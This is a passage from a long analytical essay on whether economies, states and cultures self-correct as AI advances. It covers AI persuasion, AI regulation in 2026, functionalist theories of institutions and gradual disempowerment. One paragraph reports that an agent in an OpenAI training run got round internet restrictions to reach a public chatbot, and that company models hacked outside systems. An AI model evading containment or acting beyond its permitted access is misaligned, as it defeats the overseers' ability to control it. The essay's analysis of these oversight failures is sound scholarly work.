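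Acting quickly didn't guarantee a low death rate, though. Peru ordered a strict lockdown a week before Britain and still had one of the highest death rates in the world. Many Peruvians knew about the danger but lived on each day's earnings and had no refrigerator, so they kept going to work and to crowded markets.

### Cyberattacks, persuasion and surprise

The essayist expects AI-assisted hacking to follow the COVID pattern. Most people have poor computer security but have suffered little for it, because attacks take skilled labour and few targets are worth the effort. AI could remove that protection by reducing the labour required. But defenders will have AI too, and people who have been careless can still make many easy improvements, such as adding a second login step, not opening strange links or, at worst, going back to cash.

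Some people fear that AI will be able to persuade anyone of anything. The essayist replies that once everybody knows this, a convincing argument stops being evidence.

For example, suppose a listener is 50% sure of a claim and knows that people can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Such an argument is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. If AI can produce a convincing argument for every claim, true or false, hearing one should leave the listener's confidence at 50%.

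The calculation protects only listeners who know the odds have changed. Someone who still uses the old figures will become 80% confident in a false claim as readily as in a true one. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that many people have no idea what current models can do, and described a streamer who played an entirely AI-generated quiz and kept praising the writing, while almost nobody in the audience noticed. Even well-informed listeners can no longer learn much from arguments. The essayist accepts losses of this kind, and gives the example of phone videos from strangers, which used to provide quick evidence of distant events.

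The essayist also says adaptation could fail when AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and sudden, but thinks this situation would rarely last, since anyone who used the capability aggressively would reveal it. However, the three conditions tend to occur together, which makes the combination more likely than if they were independent. Three independent conditions with a 10% chance each would coincide in one case in a thousand, but if they always occurred together, they would coincide in one in ten.

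An event in December 2026 came close to the exception. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. For a time, a few people at two companies held a dangerous discovery that nobody outside could prepare for. The companies told the American government first and kept their methods secret. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported the White House's assessment that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Defenders got a head start because the two companies chose to give them one, but a criminal group or hostile government would have had good reason to keep the same discovery secret.

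### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on time than on alarm. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because they first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train people to work in them. If AI meets similar obstacles, institutions will have time to adjust.

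Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies know how to stop races in which companies cut corners on safety. Such races have been common, including in steamboats, meatpacking, mining and the early garment industry. A company saves money by taking risks that fall on other people, until regulators make it pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, they think safer companies have done better in the market. Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

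The examples show that such correction is possible, but it was seldom quick. American steamboat boilers had been exploding since the 1810s, and Congress passed an effective inspection law only in 1852. The two raise social media themselves as a counterexample. Regulators have been slow to act on it, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a product. After a car crash, investigators can examine the wreck and identify the manufacturer, but when a teenager becomes unhappy, researchers can argue for years about whether an app had anything to do with it. Correction is likely to be faster for AI harms that resemble car crashes than for those that resemble the harms of social media.

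A published reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about misuse, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan describe and answer his objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

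Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The delay that protects workers from sudden replacement therefore does not protect a hospital from a hacker. Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose broad restrictions, because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months. They prefer to build resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, through measures such as paying security experts to find flaws in the software of schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

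It is unclear whether anybody will build that resilience. In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor have since sounded less comfortable, writing that efforts at resilience "are not automatic" and calling the American government's record "underwhelming". Restricting six companies by law takes one decision, but building resilience requires money and cooperation from many public bodies, in a country where many different people can block a policy.

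By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they call resilience "the most neglected component today", a year and a half after the first essay recommended it, and say that institutions need serious reform. Of the four positions on self-correction, theirs is the conditional one. They think society probably has time to adapt, but they don't assume it will use that time.

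### What alarm about AI has produced so far

According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, safety fears have taken over the debate about AI at least once a year since the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause in 2023. The alarm in September 2026 followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

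The first to react was a company. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. The people who saw the fault could fix it at once, which is the kind of prompt negative feedback a self-correcting system needs.

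But they could also have ignored it. A *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Within weeks, on 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The Jerusalem Post reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January.

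Congress has been slower. On 15 September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, an alliance that *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents as unusual. Two days later, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

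By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier (most advanced) AI models, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release, which the article says would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

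Public opinion seems to have shifted the proposals in the direction the thermostat model predicts. A June draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Her December bill and the other two leave stronger state laws in place. But Obernolte has not joined her bill, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, so the bills have become stronger but have gained little of the support they would need to pass.

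For now, the binding rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

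| Response | Date of decision | Main duties begin | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | September 2026 | At once | OpenAI |
| White House accord | September 2026 | December 2026 to January 2027 | Nobody in law |
| California law | September 2025 | January 2026 | The state |
| New York law | December 2025 | January 2027 | The state |
| Illinois law | July 2026 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 | The state |
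| Federal bills | None yet | For the SAFE AI Act, mostly 18 months after passage | A new federal regulator |

The two quickest responses depend on the companies' goodwill. The state laws are binding, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day of the accord, according to Basu. The fine would hardly matter to a company that stood to gain from a few weeks' lead, though the publicity might.

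The open letter that called for a pause appeared in March 2023, and three years and eight months later the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI. Unless Congress acts on the three proposals before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would also take the longest to work. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first month, most of its measures would not start until the summer of 2028, though the government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months "a very, very long wait" at the present rate of progress.

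## The claim that institutions which work badly are weeded out

Prices and elections correct a system only when somebody responds to them. Another argument holds that systems also correct themselves through selection, which needs no such response. Firms, laws and customs that work badly lose money, wars or followers until they disappear, while those that work well last and spread. If selection acts on whole societies, a problem can go away without anyone having understood it, and an institution that has lasted for centuries is probably a good one.

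### Every custom has its use

Sociologists and anthropologists came to a similar view of lasting institutions, but seldom described how bad ones disappear. Their doctrine, functionalism, treats a society as something like a living body whose parts work together to keep it alive. Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, argued in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) that even crime is useful to a society, because the anger it arouses reminds people of the rules they share. But he warned that showing what a practice is good for does not explain how it arose, and that a custom can outlive its usefulness through habit.

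The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski lived in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. He noticed that the islanders used no magic when they fished in the calm lagoon but a great deal when they fished in the open sea, and concluded that magic gave people confidence where skill alone could not protect them. In a 1926 encyclopaedia article he extended the idea to all cultures, writing that "every custom, material object, idea and belief fulfils some vital function". If he was right, a lasting practice that looks cruel or pointless must be doing some good that the observer hasn't found yet.

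In the 1950s the American sociologist Talcott Parsons listed four functions that every society must perform. It must draw resources from its surroundings, mainly through the economy, and set and pursue common goals, mainly through government. It must also hold its members together, for example through law, and pass on its values through families, schools and religion. He argued that when something disturbs this arrangement, people renegotiate their roles and the society settles into a new balance. But he allowed that a sharp enough shock could break a society up, so his view was conditional, much like Leijonhufvud's idea of a corridor.

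### Firms, property and inherited rules

Economists had a clearer mechanism. In 1950 Armen Alchian answered critics who said that managers know too little to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, even though no traveller chose it for its petrol. In the same way, firms that happen to cover their costs stay open and the others close. Alchian claimed only that the survivors are better than their actual rivals, since a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf".

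In 1953 Milton Friedman made a bolder claim, that surviving firms do about as well as any firm could, rather than just better than their rivals. He argued that a firm whose behaviour is far from profit-maximising will lose resources and can last only if somebody keeps adding money from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit.

In 1967 Harold Demsetz similarly argued that property rights emerge once the gain from having them exceeds the cost of creating and enforcing them. The Innu of eastern Canada, whom he called the Montagnais, had once hunted beaver freely for their own use. When European traders began buying furs, each hunter had a reason to take too many, and families came to hold separate territories where they could leave animals to breed.

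The American bison had a different fate. In the 1870s tanners learned to turn bison hides into useful leather, and European demand soared. According to the economist M. Scott Taylor, hunters killed the 10 to 15 million animals left on the Great Plains in just over ten years. Demsetz's theory can accommodate this, because the herds roamed too widely for anyone to fence them in cheaply. But then the theory no longer implies that property rights will appear wherever people need them.

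Friedrich Hayek made the most ambitious version of the argument in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* and later in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). People follow rules about honesty, property and contracts that nobody designed and few could justify. Hayek thought that groups that happened to adopt useful rules grew, attracted outsiders and displaced their neighbours. He inferred that reformers should hesitate before abolishing inherited rules, which may reflect long experience that nobody remembers. Yet he did not claim that the surviving traditions were good.

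### From a benefit to an explanation

All these arguments are functional explanations, which explain why a practice exists by the benefits it brings to a group or system. They are tempting because almost any practice benefits somebody. The American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn argued that even the buttons on the sleeves of men's jackets, which fasten nothing, are useful because they comfort people by preserving something familiar.

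Robert Merton, a former student of Parsons, wanted to keep functional analysis but rejected the assumption that every practice must help, and he asked sociologists to count harmful effects as well. A practice can also help one group and hurt another. For example, a shared religion may unite a congregation but lead to war with the next town. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) also insisted on separating what people intend from what their actions bring about, since motive and function "vary independently".

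Merton's other objection was that a different practice might do the same job. His best example was the political machine, the corrupt party organisation that ran many American cities. Its bosses found jobs for poor immigrants and helped them when they got into trouble with the law, without asking many questions. Reformers who threw out the bosses often saw them return, because nobody else was providing this help. A welfare office could have provided it without the corruption.

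The philosopher Carl Hempel turned this objection into a point of logic in 1959. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, reproduces his analysis, which applies to a society as follows:

1. The society is working adequately.
2. It can work adequately only if a certain need is met.
3. Practice X would meet that need.
4. Therefore the society has practice X.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than X might meet the need. A vertebrate needs its blood to circulate, for example, but an artificial pump could do that instead of a heart. Changing the third step to "only X would meet that need" would make the argument valid, but that claim is usually false. Without that change, the argument shows only that something meets the need.

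Robert Cummins adds that even a valid deduction would not be an explanation. One can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow isn't the reason the building is there. He also imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto an old mosaic, where villagers have used it for centuries as a sundial. Telling the time is the stone's function, but that doesn't explain how the stone got there.

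The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster held that a practice can be explained by its benefit only if there is a feedback loop in which the benefit helps to keep the practice going, even though nobody intended the benefit or noticed where it came from. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he argued that competition among firms supplies such a loop, since a profitable habit keeps a firm in business. He thought most functional explanations in social science had nothing comparable. Marxists, for instance, could describe any government policy as serving capitalism, so no evidence could count against the claim. If a policy helped a particular company, it served that capitalist, and if it restrained the company, it served the capitalist class.

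In comments on students' papers, collected as *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright explained what a functional explanation requires. A student had mentioned a cereal advertisement that credited breakfast with improving children's marks, when social class was the real reason. Wright pointed out that even if breakfast did improve marks, a functional explanation would also have to show that good marks lead children to keep eating breakfast.

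G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, thought Elster was asking for too much. He replied that one can have good evidence that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, without knowing how the usefulness produced the necks. Naturalists before Darwin were in that position. The evidence would come from comparing cases to see whether a practice tends to appear where it would be useful and to be absent where it would not. But Cohen conceded that Marxists had not yet explained how their own examples worked.

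Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, agrees with Elster that an explanation needs a mechanism, but thinks this requirement gives functional explanation a better foundation than Cohen's approach does. The philosopher Harold Kincaid argues in *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* that functional explanations are common in some of the best current social science and are sometimes compelling. Sociologists who study populations of organisations, for example, track thousands of newspapers or breweries from founding to closure to see which traits go with survival. Their work supports Kincaid, but only for organisations that exist in large numbers and often fail.

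### What a need can predict

The argument that jobs must survive because an economy needs customers is a prediction based on a need. Hempel's objection applies with more force to a claim about the future. Someone explaining an existing practice can at least observe that the society is working, but a forecaster who assumes that it will keep working is assuming the point in dispute.

Without that assumption, the argument shows only that if the economy keeps working, its customers will get money from somewhere. They could get it from wages, public benefits or dividends from a national fund. The customers could also be a small group of owners, or other companies. Each outcome would mean a different future for someone who now lives on a salary, and the need for customers does not determine which will happen.

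Hempel thought a functional analysis could yield predictions only if it included a hypothesis of self-regulation, specifying which disturbances the system can recover from, under what conditions, and which states it would return to. The claim that "society will adapt" includes none of this, so no outcome short of extinction would refute it.

Even a well-specified modern theory of institutions predicts rather little. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala hold that institutions exist and persist because they help people to coordinate, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. Larue (2025) objects in *Against Guala and Hindriks' Functionalist Theory of Institutions* that many different rules would let people coordinate. Drivers could keep left, keep right, or keep right on weekdays and left at weekends. The theory doesn't determine which rule people will adopt, or whether it will be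 efficient or fair.

Sweden, which Louis Larue uses as an example, drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters voted against switching. Parliament later overruled them, and the whole country switched sides early one Sunday morning. The awkward rule had lasted for generations, until the government changed it, because no driver could safely abandon it alone.

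Larger institutions can be poorly organized in more ways. The philosopher Daniel Little's blog post *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) describes a university as a collection of procedures left behind by past disputes. The university does educate students, but we shouldn't expect its parts to fit together in the best way for doing so.

### What selection requires

Selection could still work better than these examples suggest under some conditions. There must be many units, or luck will decide which ones survive. The units must differ from one another, and success must spread, either because successful units grow or because others copy them. Failures must also be frequent enough to show which practices are good and which are bad, but enough units must survive to learn from those failures.

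| Condition | Firms | States | One world civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 6 million with employees in the United States | About 195 | 1 |
| Differences | Large | Large | Nothing to compare it with |
| Copying | Quick, through growth, imitation and staff who change jobs | Slow, and rulers can block it | No other to copy from |
| Failure | About half of new ones close within five years | Rare since 1945 | The first total failure is the last |

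Suppose that each century a certain mistake ruins one in a hundred of those that make it. If all American firms made it, about 60,000 would fail over the century, and the rest would have plenty of warning. If all states made it, about two would fail, and historians would argue over the reasons. A world civilisation that made it would last 10,000 years on average, and no other civilisation would be left to learn from its failure.

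Even among firms, selection is slower than Friedman's argument implies. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. Failing firms can also survive with outside support, as Friedman acknowledged. According to Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap, banks were keeping alive about 30% of Japan's listed non-financial companies in the early 2000s.

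Faster selection would not always help, because a firm's survival depends on its own profits. Layoffs that raise one firm's profits can reduce other firms' sales, because laid-off workers have less to spend. Economists call this loss a demand externality. If many firms automate, a firm that holds back has higher costs and may be the first to close. Competition then removes the firms whose wages would have given customers money to spend.

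States once faced strong selection. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He argued that war had favoured states that could raise taxes and armies, not necessarily those that treated people best. In Poland, for example, a single deputy could veto anything in parliament until a new constitution abolished the veto in 1791. Alarmed by the reform, Russia and Prussia took much of the country in 1793 and divided the rest with Austria in 1795. Poland did not exist as a state again until 1918.

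### Harmful practices that last

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected evidence against Malinowski's view in *Sick Societies* (1992). He argued that small traditional societies, like large modern ones, often keep customs that injure their members, and that his colleagues had been too ready to find hidden benefits in such customs. Selection removes a custom only if it does enough damage to destroy the group or make its members give it up, so a custom can cause much suffering and still survive.

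One of his cases was the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, who believed that semen promoted fertility. In one rite, a bride had sex with many men of her husband's clan. The resulting infections appear to have left many women infertile. Because the Marind-anim thought the rite brought fertility, childlessness gave them a reason to continue it. They kept up their numbers partly by kidnapping children in raids on other peoples, which hid the effect of the infertility on their population.

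Rising seas cut the Tasmanians off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. They later gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish, though fish were plentiful. Some archaeologists think hunting seals and gathering shellfish was a better use of their time. If this was a loss, the Tasmanians survived for thousands of years without correcting it, and they had no rival society nearby to copy or be displaced by.

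Harmful institutions are even harder to remove when somebody powerful profits from them. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson describe how Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985, pulled up the railway to the south and sold off the track and rolling stock. The railway had carried coffee and cocoa to the coast from the south, which supported his opponents. A state marketing board also paid farmers less than half the world price for their crops and kept the difference. These policies ruined the economy but benefited Stevens.

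A ruler can lose from a reform that makes the country much richer. Suppose national income is 100 and he takes half of it. A reform would double national income to 200 but limit him to 20%. His income would fall from 50 to 40, while everyone else's would rise from 50 to 160. The others could pay him 20 a year to accept and still be much better off. But once he has given up power he can't make them pay, and if he keeps power they can't trust him to leave the reform alone. Acemoglu and Robinson think a main reason such bargains don't happen is that neither side can make a binding promise. They think bad institutions can change, but they expect this to happen through political struggle, often during an upheaval, and the change may only replace one set of profiteers with another.

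### The Lethal Reality Hypothesis

Selection among firms or states removes some failures, but *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition makes the survival of civilisation as a whole less likely. The author supposes there is good evidence that Cthulhu, the monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable sum to stop him. The author doubts they would. A country that pays for the defence has less to spend on growth and weapons than one that doesn't, and a politician who raises taxes for it loses to one who promises quicker benefits, so people who take the threat seriously keep losing influence.

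Competition could reward preparation if disasters were frequent and mild enough. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are common and most individuals survive them. But threats to a whole civilisation are rare and may leave no survivors. The risk also accumulates, so with a 1% chance of extinction each century, the chance of surviving is about 90% over 1,000 years, 37% over 10,000 and 0.004% over 100,000.

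The post's author also argues that a civilisation's resources can typically shrink even when they grow on average. Suppose they rise by 50% or fall by 40% each period, with equal probability. Averaged over many imaginary worlds, resources grow by 5% a period. But one rise and one fall leave a world with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it started with, so the typical world shrinks, and humanity has only one world. The author admits that this reasoning alone would imply that every species that has ever lived was doomed, and concludes only that survival requires a strong corrective mechanism. The author thinks humanity probably lacks one, but warns that the whole model could easily be wrong.

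The figures for long-run survival assume that the risk never falls. If it started at 1% a century and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. One commenter suggests a similar decline, arguing that a civilisation with all possible technology would probably face little further danger, and that richer societies can spend more on safety. The author replies that safety may not keep its share of the budget.

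The same commenter's best objection is that lists of dangers leave out the ones people routinely deal with, and so make the world look less self-correcting than it is. Everybody would die if people stopped eating, for example, yet nobody lists this as a threat to humanity, because hunger makes people eat several times a day. The author accepts the example but answers that a few threats without such feedback would be enough. The commenter also points to the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, which shows that competing states can sometimes agree to make sacrifices for a distant benefit.

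Other commenters argue that competition takes place at several levels. Within a tribe, selfish members may do better than generous ones, but a tribe full of selfish members loses to its neighbours or dies out, and the same may hold for nations. One reader doubts that there have ever been enough societies for such competition to have much effect. Another answers that a few are enough if ideas can spread, because people can study a vanished neighbour and change their own ways. The next objection is that a tribe quickly notices a member who steals food but might never trace a person who released an engineered virus, which could harm every tribe at once.

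These objections work best for dangers that strike one place first and let others learn from it. The author, who is Ukrainian, gives Ukraine as a country-scale example of such a warning. In the author's view, before the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022, people who wanted to prepare for war mostly lost out to people with other priorities. Afterwards society reorganised around survival, but it had time to do so only because the first assault failed, which the author attributes largely to Russian incompetence.

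## The claim that correction depends on people being needed

A shop that cheats its customers loses them, and a government that mistreats its people may face strikes, unpaid taxes or soldiers who refuse orders. People can restrain the powerful because the powerful need something from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need is the main reason economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. If AI takes over the work that people do for these systems, people will have little left to withhold, and the feedback that corrects the systems will weaken.

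Jan Kulveit and his five co-authors call the result gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Firms, ministries and lonely people each choose AI because it is cheaper or better, and people's collective influence can shrink even if every AI does exactly what its user asks.

People influence social systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also just by being needed to run them. Nobody has ever seen an economy or an army run without people, so it is easy to overlook how much this second kind of influence matters. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that states have murdered their own citizens. But even those states needed workers and soldiers, and they think this dependence eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs.

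### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how the economy works. Farmers, shippers and baristas work mostly to earn a living, and in doing so they make it easy for a stranger to buy a cup. She can pay for it because others pay for her work. Consumers do most of the spending in the United States, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms will cater to whoever receives it instead.

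In the milder version of this future, people live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable during an economic boom.

Kulveit et al. describe one possible path in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A government that relied on wage figures would see good news until late in the process. Meanwhile, students and employers who expect automation may stop paying for training. People would then be less able to compete with AI, which would lead to more automation and even less training.

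Culture is the second system. Ideas and customs need people to hold them, so a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Marind-anim show how weak this protection can be, but Kulveit and his co-authors fear that AI could remove it. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an ideology could spread without many living followers. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

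This is the most speculative part of the argument. Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so selection still depended mostly on human taste.

The argument about the state rests on more history. Kulveit and his co-authors draw on Charles Tilly's work on how European rulers had to make concessions to get taxes and soldiers. Governments built schools partly because they wanted skilled workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan an educated population later helped bring democracy. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting nearby did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

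Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that uncertainty for a ruler. If AI companies also paid most of the taxes, the ruler would lose less by neglecting everyone else. Elections could continue, but officials might depend on AI to draft, explain and enforce laws, until neither voters nor politicians understood the decisions made in their name.

### The shell game

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence one another in harmful ways through the same links that some people expect to keep them in check, such as a state's regulation of a market. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking.

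If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it can replace lost wages but still weaken citizens' position. The government no longer depends on their taxes, so citizens have nothing to withhold if it ignores them, and it can threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people must rely on politics for their livelihood just as their influence over politics weakens.

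In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares a recurring conversation to the street swindle in which the ball is always under another cup. When he explains how automation could destroy people's economic power, listeners reply that the state will redistribute income. When he explains how the state could stop responding to citizens, they point to democratic institutions and cultural values. When he turns to culture, they suggest there may be an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable in isolation, but a falling need for people weakens the economy, the state and culture together. Kulveit has noticed this habit especially among people who specialise in one of the three.

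*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a kind of company, the A-corp, through which courts could hold AI agents liable, and considers whether A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. It suggests taxing AI and redistributing the money to address the loss of income. For other kinds of disempowerment, it says the remedies "will be political", because humans will still vote and regulate AI. This assumes that votes will keep their force once the state no longer needs the voters, which Kulveit doubts. Flight, Imas and Smith similarly pass the problem from markets to governments.

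Passing a problem from one social system to another can be right, because states do redistribute income. But anyone who relies on the second system should explain why it would keep responding to people after the first has stopped.

Some AI researchers told Kulveit that the problem can wait, since future AI will either solve it or have already destroyed us. He replies that a company or a government will probably build such an AI, and that it will serve its builder before ordinary people. His evidence about how people react is anecdotal, and he presents it as a personal impression that his co-authors don't necessarily share.

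### Objections to the argument

Many readers doubt that disempowerment would stay gradual. A small group with the best AI might seize power, or AI might advance so fast that people lose control within months. Kulveit accepts that his argument matters most if neither happens first, and adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. This objection does not support the claim that social systems correct themselves, since it means people would lose power sooner.

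Others say that people sometimes act against their immediate incentives because they can see where those incentives lead, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) develops this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat society as passive. He expects people who lose their jobs or autonomy to organise against those whose living depends on AI. The displaced would include skilled professionals, who are better able to organise than most workers whom machines replaced in the past. He also doubts that one process would engulf the whole world, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

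Jedlička is probably right that disempowerment would meet resistance, but resistance doesn't ensure correction. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also cites the American screenwriters who won rules on the use of AI in 2023. They won by striking for almost five months, which hurt the studios because the studios needed scripts. If a studio could get equally good scripts from a machine, the same strike would achieve little. His point about differences between countries is stronger, since others could copy a country that kept people in control, though Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind its rivals.

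Other critics want a worked example that follows one country year by year, because a general argument about incentives is hard to test. They also ask how the process could end in catastrophe if AI does what its owners want, since some humans would still be in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard. People delegate decisions all the time and remain free to change the rules, so disempowerment is permanent only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly that people would lose influence. Their case that people couldn't regain it depends on surveillance and automated force becoming good enough to defeat any revolt, which nobody has yet seen.

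Another difficulty is that people can be needed and still be treated badly. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them atrociously. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but citizens receive most of the benefits. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work. The history of work alone therefore can't show how people would fare without it, because their ability to organise, vote and fight also matters.

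### Whether an economy needs human buyers

The popular argument against all this is that businesses need customers. Walter Reuther, the American car workers' leader, is said to have told Henry Ford's company that robots don't buy cars. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) makes the argument more formally, holding that if AI replaced all human labour and nobody redistributed income, demand would collapse and keep collapsing. But its equation covers only how much machines and capital can produce, and whether anybody buys the output is a separate assumption. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the economy always produces as much as it can, and admits that this rules out a slump caused by displaced workers.

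Owners could do some of the buying. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) calculates how much they would have to spend. Suppose a worker earns 100 and spends 80% of it in the sector where she works. AI replaces her at a cost of 40, and she recovers 30% of her income elsewhere. The sector loses 80% of the 70 she no longer earns, or 56, while the owner saves 60. To make up the loss, the owner must spend 93% of the saving in the same sector. Even if the AI cost only 10, the owner would have to spend 62%. In Imas's model, owners spend 20% of extra income. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that under plausible conditions owners narrow the gap but can't close it. However, it counts only owners' consumption, and they also invest.

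The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in the 1890s that investment could fill the whole gap in demand. In a passage quoted in Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), Tugan-Baranovsky accepts that replacing a worker with a machine reduces demand for consumer goods, but says that growing demand for machinery and materials makes up for it. Total demand could therefore rise while people consumed less.

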